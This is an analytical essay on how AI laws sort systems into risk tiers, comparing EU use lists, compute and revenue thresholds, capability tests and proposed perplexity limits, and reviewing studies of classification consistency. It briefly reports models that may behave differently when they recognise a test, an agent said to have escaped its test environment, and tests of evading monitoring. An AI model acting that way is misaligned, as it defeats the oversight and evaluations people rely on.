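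This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence that the models didn't help, because so few people finished the core tasks that even a large effect would have been hard to detect. By a standard approximation, if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

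The trial is relevant to CB-1, which covers people with basic training and known weapons. It suggests that a company relying only on written tests could place a model in that tier too early. The precaution may still be sensible, because a company that waited for laboratory proof would have to release the model first or hold it back for months. The trial provides little evidence about CB-2, because no participant was an expert trying to create something new.

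The trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after it ended. Anthropic released three new models or upgrades in less than half that time, between 1 September and 9 November 2026. A company could run smaller laboratory trials more often, but they would miss some effects large enough for this trial to detect.

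## Should the trigger be use, capability, computing power or a score?

Computing power is an attractive trigger for regulators because a developer can work out in minutes how much computation it used to train an AI model, while a laboratory trial of what the model can help people do takes months. But computation isn't dangerous in itself. Regulators could also rely on a list of uses, as the EU does for AI systems, or on a score. The choice determines which systems the rules miss and how easily a developer can stay in a lower tier.

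### Lists of uses

Lists of uses are predictable, and a developer's customers and rivals can check how it classified a system without measuring anything. But a list covers only the uses its drafters thought of. The EU's list dates from a 2021 proposal, made more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the European Commission update the list in Annex III without a new law. The Commission adopts a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months (they can extend this to six). The AI Act itself took more than three years to pass. A new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. In comparing the risks, the Commission must consider:

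- the system's purpose, and how widely people use it or are likely to
- the kind and amount of data it processes
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it
- any harm it has already caused, and documented concerns about it
- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect
- whether those people depend on the result or are in a weak position
- how easily someone could correct or reverse the result
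- the benefits of using the system
- the protection that other EU laws already provide

The European Commission has to review the list every year. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. According to its draft guidelines, it can also change the exceptions for minor tasks.

Under these rules, the Commission could add AI that runs a power grid, because critical infrastructure is already one of the eight areas. It probably couldn't add companion chatbots for lonely teenagers, however much harm they did, because none of the areas fits. To cover them, Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act. The Commission doesn't have to report on whether the Act needs new areas until August 2028, and after that only every four years.

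The requirement of equal risk is hard to apply because nobody measured the risk of the uses already on the list and, as Gasiola and colleagues found, the EU has no official method for doing so. The Act also doesn't specify whether a new use has to be as risky as the riskiest entry on the list or only the least risky, so the Commission could justify adding or rejecting a use by choosing which entry to compare it with.

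Critics can fairly call the list a political choice, and better measurement would not have avoided that choice, because somebody has to decide whether wrongly refusing a loan is worse than wrongly failing a student. Elected legislators are better placed to decide that than an assessor who builds the answer into a formula.

### Assessing each system by scenario

Claudio Novelli and colleagues proposed a more precise alternative in *AI risk assessment* (2024). They objected that the Act sorts systems by broad fields of application and offers no clear method for assessing risk in a concrete situation. Their method borrows from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which treats a risk such as flooding as the result of several interacting factors. An assessor would construct a realistic scenario for the AI system and examine the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and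 how people would respond. A proportionality test would then weigh competing values, such as privacy and public safety.

Suppose a bakery uses a CV-ranking tool to choose among five applicants, and the owner interviews all five. A supermarket chain uses the same tool to reject most of its 200,000 applicants a year before anyone reads their CVs. The EU's list puts the tool in the high-risk tier in both cases. An assessment by scenario would probably put the bakery's use in a lower tier, which seems right because few people are exposed and the owner would notice a bad ranking.

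Gasiola and colleagues also want to bring measurement into the Act, but they interpret its tiers as the result of weighing the risk without any rules, the benefits of the system's purpose, how far the rules would reduce the risk, and what the rules would cost companies and regulators. On their account, the right tier is the lowest one that leaves an acceptable balance. This explains why the Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions but makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. A system that checks whether a pilot is exhausted may be just as intrusive, but its purpose is more valuable, so it is high-risk instead of banned.

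Both approaches are expensive, especially for small companies, and give the developer room to manipulate the result. A developer that chooses the scenario can describe the bakery and leave out the supermarket. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it harder to pick the most flattering one but would add to the cost. The developer also has to classify the tool before it knows who will buy it.

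These objections are much weaker when the Commission does the assessing. It has to study a use only once to decide whether to add it to the list, and it has no product to sell. Scenarios would give it a better basis for comparing risks, as Article 7 requires, and developers could keep working from a list.

### Computing power

The EU uses computing power to sort general-purpose models and has a separate upper tier for those with "systemic risk". A model belongs in that tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications) to train it.

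A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this compute threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer has to test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier even if it is below the threshold, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

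The usual estimate of the computation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

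6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the EU threshold. Anyone can do this calculation if the developer publishes the two numbers. The developer can do it before training starts, which is earlier than any capability test can give an answer.

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The number must be higher now, but many developers keep their figures secret, so outsiders can only estimate it, and their estimates can be far off. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported that this was far less than outsiders had assumed, and that some of these models advanced the state of the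 art.

The disclosure matters because California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, says the figure includes even the later stages of training and calls the news bad for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The thresholds may still cover the company's most dangerous models, but they evidently miss some very capable ones.

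A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the EU threshold. The Commission can change the number by delegated act, but it would have to guess how fast methods are improving.

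Developers can also make a model more capable without further training by letting it reason for longer before it answers. The computing power used to run a model doesn't add to its training total, even if a company runs it on ten times as many computers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many governments had built their rules on the assumption that more capable models come from ever larger training runs.

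### Why American states look at revenue

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, defined large developers by their spending on computation. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the governor and legislative leaders had agreed to replace that test with the same $500 million revenue threshold so that the two states would have a common benchmark. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

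Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts, and a company can't reduce it by training more efficiently. A revenue threshold also spares small firms duties they could hardly afford. But revenue measures a developer's ability to pay for safety work and has little to do with how dangerous the model is. A start-up that has raised billions but sells nothing could train the most capable model in the world and avoid the heavier duties.

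The states' tests are also cumulative:

Heavier duties = more than 10^26 operations AND more than $500 million in revenue

Each added condition excludes more models, so the revenue test can't bring in those that the compute threshold misses. New York's definition of a frontier model brings in some of them by including distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's output to give them similar capabilities. A distilled model can be nearly as capable as the original with a fraction of the computation. However, the agreed version still covers a distilled model's developer only if that developer has $500 million in revenue.

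### Tests of capability

Legislators could instead base the tier directly on what a model can do, as AI companies do in their own frameworks. Unlike a threshold based on computing power or revenue, this would cover a small model that can help someone make a weapon and exclude a very large one that is only good at translation.

The result of a capability assessment depends on the tests, though, and on how hard the tester tries to bring out the model's abilities. Developers have to train a model before they can test it, and by then someone could have stolen it. The tests may also become less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them.

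Capability tests also become outdated, like lists of uses, because testers look for the dangers they already have in mind. Pachocki says he doesn't know what the next important capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He therefore proposes watching a more general number.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen, so a lower number is better. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which they also call pretraining loss:

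log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text. A model that gives a probability of one half to each token that actually comes next has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more of them when log-perplexity, as OpenAI measures it, reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. One example would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

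In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies limit how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They want companies to share the rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, and it says the pause set it back against competitors.

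Altman and Brockman's proposal leaves out most of what a working tier scheme needs. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

If the limit is near Pachocki's range, there may be little time to develop a new way of monitoring AI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's models would take about eleven months to go from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, and less than seven weeks at the new one.

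Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. He illustrated this with four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Faisal gives the figures.

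| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) also points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

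Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such token would give the model infinite perplexity and keep it on the permitted side of any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

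The third drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of environments, and flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

Companies also can't directly compare their models' loss per token, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) warned that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a simple comparison would make its models look closer to the limit than they are. The companies could probably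 fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create a shared test text.

The gains from reinforcement learning are a more serious problem. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that models anyone can download, when compared at the same perplexity, gained capability about 52 percent as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would slow progress by about half. The effect might be smaller, since companies that couldn't improve the first stage of training would spend more on reinforcement learning.

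OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't account for later training, and he also proposed limits based on "other measurements". Kaplan would add a measure of the finished model's capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple perplexity limit as a start. But they worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force and could then use them all at once when it was lifted, which could make their models improve very suddenly.

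The four models in Kaplan's comparison suggest a sensible role for perplexity. A low value is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high value is poor evidence that it isn't. The same is true of computing power. Regulators could therefore use either number to move a model into a higher tier, but shouldn't accept it as proof that a model belongs in a lower one:

Higher tier = above the compute threshold OR past the perplexity limit OR dangerous capability found in tests

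The EU comes fairly close to this, because the Commission can add models below the compute threshold. The American states do the opposite when they require every condition to be met.

### The cliff at a boundary

With any trigger, a small difference between two systems can change all the duties that apply to them. A model with 405 billion parameters reaches the EU's computing threshold at about 4.1 trillion training tokens. A developer that stops at 4.0 trillion has used 9.7 × 10^24 operations and is presumed to have no extra duties, while one that continues to 4.2 trillion has used 1.02 × 10^25 and must notify the Commission. The second model was trained on 5 percent more text and is probably no more dangerous. A points system such as Canada's questionnaire has the same problem at each of its cutoffs.

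The problem of a sharp cutoff is made worse because the estimate of six operations per parameter per token is only approximate. A regulator could add a safety margin by treating any model above 8 × 10^24 operations as over the threshold, but the cutoff would then be just as sharp at a lower number.

The EU reduces the problem in other ways. A developer just above the compute threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong in the upper tier. For high-risk systems, Gasiola and colleagues note that the Act adjusts its requirements to the system's purpose and risks, so a mildly risky system should face lighter requirements than a very risky one. Neither measure helps with a system just below the boundary. Legislators could instead increase the duties in steps as computing power rises. For example, they could require only a notification at 10^25 operations, then tests at 3 × 10^25 and stronger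 safeguards at 10^26.

Steps would be harder to build into the perplexity proposal, because a developer either trains a better model or doesn't. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have a strong reason to dispute even a difference of a few hundredths in its perplexity score.

### Systems whose use changes

A classification can also become wrong after the system goes on sale. Suppose a company buys an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email and databases, and uses it to book business trips. The company connects the agent to its personnel files so it can look up passport details. Later, a manager asks the agent to fill a vacancy, and it scores the applicants as part of the task. The agent now has a high-risk use under EU law, although nobody has altered the software.

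Under the EU Act, the company would take on the developer's duties if it had changed the agent's intended purpose, but it isn't clear that anyone did. The manager asked for a result and may not know how the agent reached it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when responsibility passes to a customer, and these could settle the question.

The Act's rules on modifications don't fit agents well either. If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on sale, the developer doesn't need a new conformity assessment for changes they planned and documented in the first one. That works for a program that updates its credit scores every month within set limits, but a developer can't plan for every task that customers will give an agent.

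Capability and compute triggers don't depend on how a model is used, so a new task can't make the classification wrong. But a model's abilities can change after release, and New York requires developers to describe how they test for this. According to National Law Review, the testing procedures must cover what could happen if someone modifies the model, runs it with more computing power or combines it with other software.

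Regulators could base an agent's tier on its permissions, meaning what it can access and what it can do without approval. The travel agent would then have needed a new classification in March, when the company connected it to the personnel files, rather than in June, after the manager's request. Companies already control such access for security reasons, so they would have a record of when it changed. But some ordinary permissions are very broad. An agent with a web browser and an email account can do a large share of office work, including hiring, so a cautious rule would put most agents in the high-risk tier from the start.

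## Do people who apply the same rules reach the same tier?

A developer and a regulator can apply the same rules to the same system and still put it in different tiers. Some researchers have measured consistency (how often people give the same answer), and a few have measured accuracy (how often they give the right one). Accuracy is harder to measure because someone first has to establish the right answer, and there are hardly any court decisions to use as a guide. Nearly all of this research concerns the EU's AI Act, and the older studies used drafts of it.

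### Business systems under the drafts

In March 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI use in industry, published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. The paper classified 106 systems from a public library of examples, covering ten business functions such as purchasing and marketing.

| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
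| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The high-risk share could therefore be anything from 18 to 58 percent. Some business functions were much easier to classify than others. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Most of the doubt came from four areas:

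- **Critical infrastructure.** It was unclear whether the European or the national definition applied, and how large a facility had to be.
- **Employment.** The drafts didn't define where recommending a task ends and allocating it begins.
- **Law enforcement.** A bank has to look for money laundering, and it was unclear whether that means it acts on behalf of the authorities.
- **Safety components.** Software that predicts when a machine will break down often isn't part of the machine. It was also unclear whether a backup system meant that the AI no longer counted.

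Whether a system was high-risk sometimes depended on which draft of the law was applied. One AI tool watched for intruders on the computer network of the Energy Saving Trust, an organisation that works on energy efficiency. If the trust counted as part of the electricity supply, the tool was high-risk under the Commission's 2021 draft, but not under the version the member states agreed in November 2022, which excluded cybersecurity tools.

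The descriptions of the systems were short. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, the initiative's non-profit affiliate, acknowledges in the notes to its public *Risk Classification Database* that missing details contributed to the unclear results. One published entry seems to combine two products, a bank's voice recognition and an online shop's search engine, and the reason given for its tier fits only the voice recognition.

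This study can't show how often people disagree, because appliedAI published a single answer for each system. In unclear cases, appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk tier, but its discussions with EU institutions suggested that most of these cases could be low-risk.

In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) worked with experts in computer science and law to classify AI products and projects from Germany under the April 2021 draft of the Act. They found that the draft would regulate about 30 percent of them and leave the rest in the low-risk tier. They, too, often couldn't tell whether a provision applied to a particular case, and they warned that their list of products wasn't representative.

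### How many systems are high-risk?

When the European Commission proposed the Act, its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, reported a much higher share among German AI startups.

The institute used a language model to collect descriptions of 2,451 AI uses from the websites of 628 startups. Five other models then classified each use, and the institute took the most common answer. Human reviewers checked the results. They couldn't classify 69 of the startups. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4 percent) were high-risk, 147 had only transparency duties, and 270 were low-risk. None was doing anything prohibited.

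The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate doesn't apply to German AI startups, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute counted startups and gave each one the tier of its riskiest use. A startup with one high-risk product and three harmless ones therefore counts as high-risk. Suppose each use has a probability p of being high-risk, independently of the others, and a startup has k uses. Then

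share of startups with a high-risk use = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The startups had about four uses each. If 7 percent of uses were high-risk, which is near the bottom of the Commission's range, the formula would give 1 − 0.93^4, or about 25 percent of startups. This matches the institute's result. The real share of uses is probably higher, because a company that makes one high-risk medical product is likely to make others, but it is impossible to tell how much higher without the institute's count of high-risk uses.

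The institute also left out the Act's exceptions for minor tasks in Article 6(3) because it had no official guidance on how to apply them. Some of the 142 startups it counted as high-risk might qualify for an exception. The 69 unclassified startups could also raise or lower the high-risk share. It would be 22.6 percent of all 628 startups if none of the 69 were high-risk and 33.6 percent if all of them were.

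The sample isn't typical of AI in general either. Startups applied to join the institute's list, or a partner, often a venture capital firm, nominated them. Many worked in health care or transport. A bank's internal fraud detector or a factory's scheduling program would not appear on such a list unless a startup sold it.

The institute finished its work before the Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026. It didn't expect the Digital Omnibus to affect the results much, because it thought the amendment changed only the deadlines. But the final version also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a few startups might now be in a lower tier.

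### Agreement between the models and the reviewers

The annex to the startup study compares the tier that the five models chose with the final tier after human review.

| Final tier | Models chose high-risk | Models chose transparency duties | Models chose low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The reviewers agreed with the models on 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6 percent. The models had put 197 startups in the high-risk tier, and the reviewers moved 55 of them down. Without the reviewers, the appliedAI Institute for Europe would have reported that 35 percent of startups were high-risk. The models assigned the high-risk tier more often than the reviewers did, even though the institute settled tied votes in favour of the lower tier.

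According to the table, the models never missed a high-risk startup, but the reviewers may have overlooked some misses because they saw the models' answer before making their own decision. A reviewer who reads a plausible explanation of why a product is low-risk may accept it without looking for a reason to disagree. The 89.6 percent therefore measures how often the reviewers accepted the models' answer. Measuring accuracy would have required reviewers who classified the startups without seeing that answer. Two reviewers checked each result independently, but the institute didn't publish how often they disagreed.

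### Testing people on the same cases

*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately people assign AI systems to risk tiers. The 16 participants all worked with AI, and seven had a legal background. They classified eight short descriptions of AI systems. Four were obvious cases because the draft Act gave the answer, and four came from academic papers that had called them difficult. Each participant classified four cases after reading the relevant articles of the draft Act and the other four using a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a tier.

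On the obvious cases, participants gave 21 correct answers out of 32 (65.6 percent) without the tree and 23 out of 32 (71.9 percent) with it. One of the two extra correct answers came from the participants with a legal background and the other from the rest. A difference of two answers is far too small to show that the tree helps. More importantly, people who worked in the field got about a third of the obvious cases wrong.

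The researchers also measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8.

| Cases and participants | Alpha without the tree | Alpha with the tree |
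|---|---|---|
| Obvious, legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Obvious, other backgrounds | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Difficult, legal background | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Difficult, other backgrounds | 0.16 | −0.03 |

No group came close to 0.67, even on the obvious cases. The tree seemed to help people without legal training on the obvious cases, but both groups agreed less on the difficult ones when they used it. With so few participants, some of these changes may be due to chance.

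The tree may have caused some of the disagreement. Its first question was whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values, and people can answer that very differently. One case was a device that measures a truck driver's tiredness and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Some participants thought it violated human dignity and should be prohibited, while others thought it helped drivers and put it in the high-risk tier. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to call every system prohibited. The Act's lists of practices and uses are narrower than the tree's first question, so people who worked directly from the final text might agree more often.

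A newer study used the Act as amended in July 2026. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five experts in AI ethics to assign risk tiers to two real open-source systems. One system ranks CVs, and all five experts called it high-risk. The other identifies organs and other structures in medical scans and predicts facts about the patient's body. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited, and one couldn't tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts agreed on this system.

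The researchers chose the second system because its classification was open to dispute, so it isn't representative of AI systems in general. The experts weren't lawyers. They had also already seen the output of a program that treated both systems as high-risk, which makes their disagreement more striking because the output may have influenced them toward the same answer.

### Do lawyers agree with each other?

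The study by Hanif and colleagues provides some direct evidence, as its seven participants with a legal background showed poor agreement. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models assess compliance with the Act, provides better evidence, but on a related task. Six legal experts rated excerpts from technical documentation, with three experts rating each excerpt. The researchers considered the experts' agreement (alpha = 0.651) moderate but too low for strong conclusions.

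The experts in that study judged whether a system complied with the Act's requirements, not which tier it belonged in. Choosing a tier might be easier, because the Act lists the high-risk uses but describes many of its requirements in general terms. But these experts had attended a training session on the relevant articles, which most developers won't have done.

Alpha can also make agreement look worse than it is. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had their experts rate 37 software requirements that their program had written. Pairs of experts agreed 91 percent of the time on whether a requirement was correct, counting a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 as correct, but alpha was −0.13. Almost every score was high, so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. The same could happen in a study of tiers if nearly all the systems were low-risk, so researchers should publish the percentage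 of agreement as well as alpha.

### Practitioners at one company

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The employees used an online decision tree, based on the final Act, that gave them definitions, examples and the name of an expert to contact.

In the first group, 11 people each classified an AI system from their own work while researchers watched. Ten of them later answered a questionnaire, and five said they felt confident using the tool on their own. The 67 people in the second group worked unobserved, and 21 of them reported trouble with particular questions. Nine of the 21 mentioned the question about whether other EU laws require an outside body to assess the product. A developer may need to know the details of about 20 laws on products from toys to aircraft to answer it.

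This study measured confidence and difficulty, not accuracy. The researchers noticed some mistakes but didn't check every answer against a correct one, so the 46 people who reported no trouble may have made mistakes too. The researchers give a plausible example: an engineer who knows the definition of "safety component" in the EU's machinery rules could apply it without realising that the AI Act defines the term differently, and so report no difficulty.

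Some participants also misread the questions about prohibited practices and considered how someone might misuse the system, although the tool asked about its intended purpose. Others couldn't tell whether their software counted as AI. The European Commission published guidelines on the definition of AI in February 2025, after the researchers had collected their data, but Schnitzer and colleagues think some of the wording is still vague.

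Employees of such a large company can usually ask its lawyers for help. The researchers deliberately excluded that help, so their results may better reflect how small firms classify products than how this company would. Participants rated having an expert available as very helpful, but only about 9 percent of the second group clicked to see the expert's contact details.

### Automatic classification

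Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested whether a language model could choose the tier by itself. They gave a medium-sized model the relevant articles of the Act and 339 descriptions of AI systems, and measured its performance with the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of systems the model put in a tier that really belong there, with recall, the share of systems belonging in the tier that the model found:

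F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the high-risk tier, precision was 0.82, recall was 0.88 and F1 was 0.85. The model found about 76 of the 86 high-risk systems and mistakenly put about 17 other systems in the tier.

| Tier | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| High-risk | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Limited risk (transparency duties) | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
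| Minimal risk | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

The model recognised only 29 percent of the minimal-risk systems and put most of the rest one tier too high. Some of these errors may come from the benchmark, which bases its limited-risk tier on Article 10 as well as on the Act's transparency rules. Article 10 sets data requirements for high-risk systems, so a model that followed the Act could lose marks.

The test's scores, including the high-risk one, may not carry over to real products. Another language model wrote all 339 descriptions, and the researchers had told it which tier each one should illustrate. For the prohibited tier, for example, they asked for systems that clearly broke the rules. Developers of real products describe them in marketing language and leave out the facts that determine the tier. Davvetas and colleagues presented the test as a demonstration and wrote that legal experts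 still need to validate the descriptions.

The startup study used real companies, so it offers a rough comparison. If we take the reviewers' final tiers as correct, the five models had a precision of 142 ÷ 197, or 0.72, and a recall of 1 for the high-risk tier. The resulting F1 of 0.84 is almost the same as the benchmark's 0.85, but the pattern of errors was different, and showing reviewers the models' answers introduced bias.

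Both studies used models well behind today's best. Newer ones probably interpret the Act better, but they can't work out facts that nobody wrote down. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues used a model from 2026 to search each system's documentation for 44 facts relevant to classification. It left 38 blank for the hiring tool and 39 for the medical one. Many of those facts may not have mattered, but two of the experts thought the medical system's documentation was not enough to support the rule that had put it in the high-risk tier.

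### Unclear law or missing facts?

Even a perfect lawyer could not have classified some of the startups from their public descriptions. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of software that predicts problems in lithium-ion batteries. The software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure or in certain regulated products, but the public description didn't make clear whether it does. Software that plans shifts may be low-risk if it relies on the expected number of customers, but could easily be high-risk if it relies on the characteristics of individual employees.

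The developer of the shift planner knows which data the tool uses, so studies based on websites exaggerate how hard classification is for developers. The battery company may still find classification hard, because it might not know where its customers will install the software.

Other disagreements come from the law and would remain even if everyone had the same facts. The experts who disagreed about the medical scanner had the same documents, and the uncertainty about safety components appears in studies from 2023 to 2026. Companies must also decide the legal question of whether an AI feature is a system of its own or part of a larger one, as the appliedAI Institute for Europe points out in *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance*. Two lawyers who answer it differently could reach different tiers even if they agree about everything else.

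The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines would settle some of these questions if the final version keeps the same answers.

| Source of doubt | Would the draft settle it? |
|---|---|
| A bank's search for money laundering | Mostly. A company that meets its own legal duty isn't acting for the police |
| Cybersecurity tools for infrastructure | Yes. They are not high-risk as safety components |
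| Several AI features that shape one decision | Mostly. They count as a single system |
| What counts as critical infrastructure | Partly. Governments designate the operators, but developers may not know which customers are on the list |
| Whether a product needs an outside assessment | Partly. The option of self-assessment doesn't lower the tier, but developers still need to know the product laws |
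| AI that has a backup | No. The examples are hard to reconcile |
| Where customers will use a product | No. This is a question of fact |

The first row would reverse one of appliedAI's results from 2023, when it assigned the high-risk tier to software that Danske Bank used to detect money laundering.

None of these studies tested whether the guidelines make people agree more often. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of lawyers the same complete product files and giving the guidelines to only one group. If the lawyers with the guidelines still disagreed with each other, the cause would have to be the law or the guidelines, because they would all have the same facts. The experiment would probably still underestimate disagreement in practice, because the lawyers would gain nothing by choosing the lower tier.

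## How can the law make developers classify their own systems?

Unlike the volunteers who classified systems for researchers, developers benefit from choosing the lower tier. A law that lets developers classify their own systems first therefore has to give them a reason to do it honestly, or at least make wrong classifications easier to find later. The table lists five duties that legislators can impose, from mildest to strictest.

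| Duty on the developer | What the authority gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the system | Grounds for complaint if the tier is wrong | High-impact AI in South Korea |
| Write down the reasons | A document it can ask for | US agencies that take a use off the presumed high-impact list |
| Register the system or notify the state | Knowledge that the system exists | Systems that use an exception in the EU |
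| Certify that the system complies | A signed statement | Cars in the US |
| Get approval first | The decision itself | Class III medical devices in the US |

Suppose a company sells software that sorts university applications. If the law only requires the company to classify the software, its managers can decide quickly and keep no record. If an official asks about the decision two years later, the managers can make up a justification then. Requiring written reasons with a reliable date prevents this, and an honest company may notice its own mistake while writing them. But officials can't ask for a document about a product they've never heard of, so some laws also require registration.

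Requiring developers to certify their own classifications makes somebody answerable for them. A manager who has to sign the certification will probably ask the engineers more questions first. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator tests some of the cars afterwards instead of approving each model. Having a regulator decide each AI system's classification would be expensive. If each of 10,000 systems took an official ten working days, the regulator would need about 450 full-time staff for a year.

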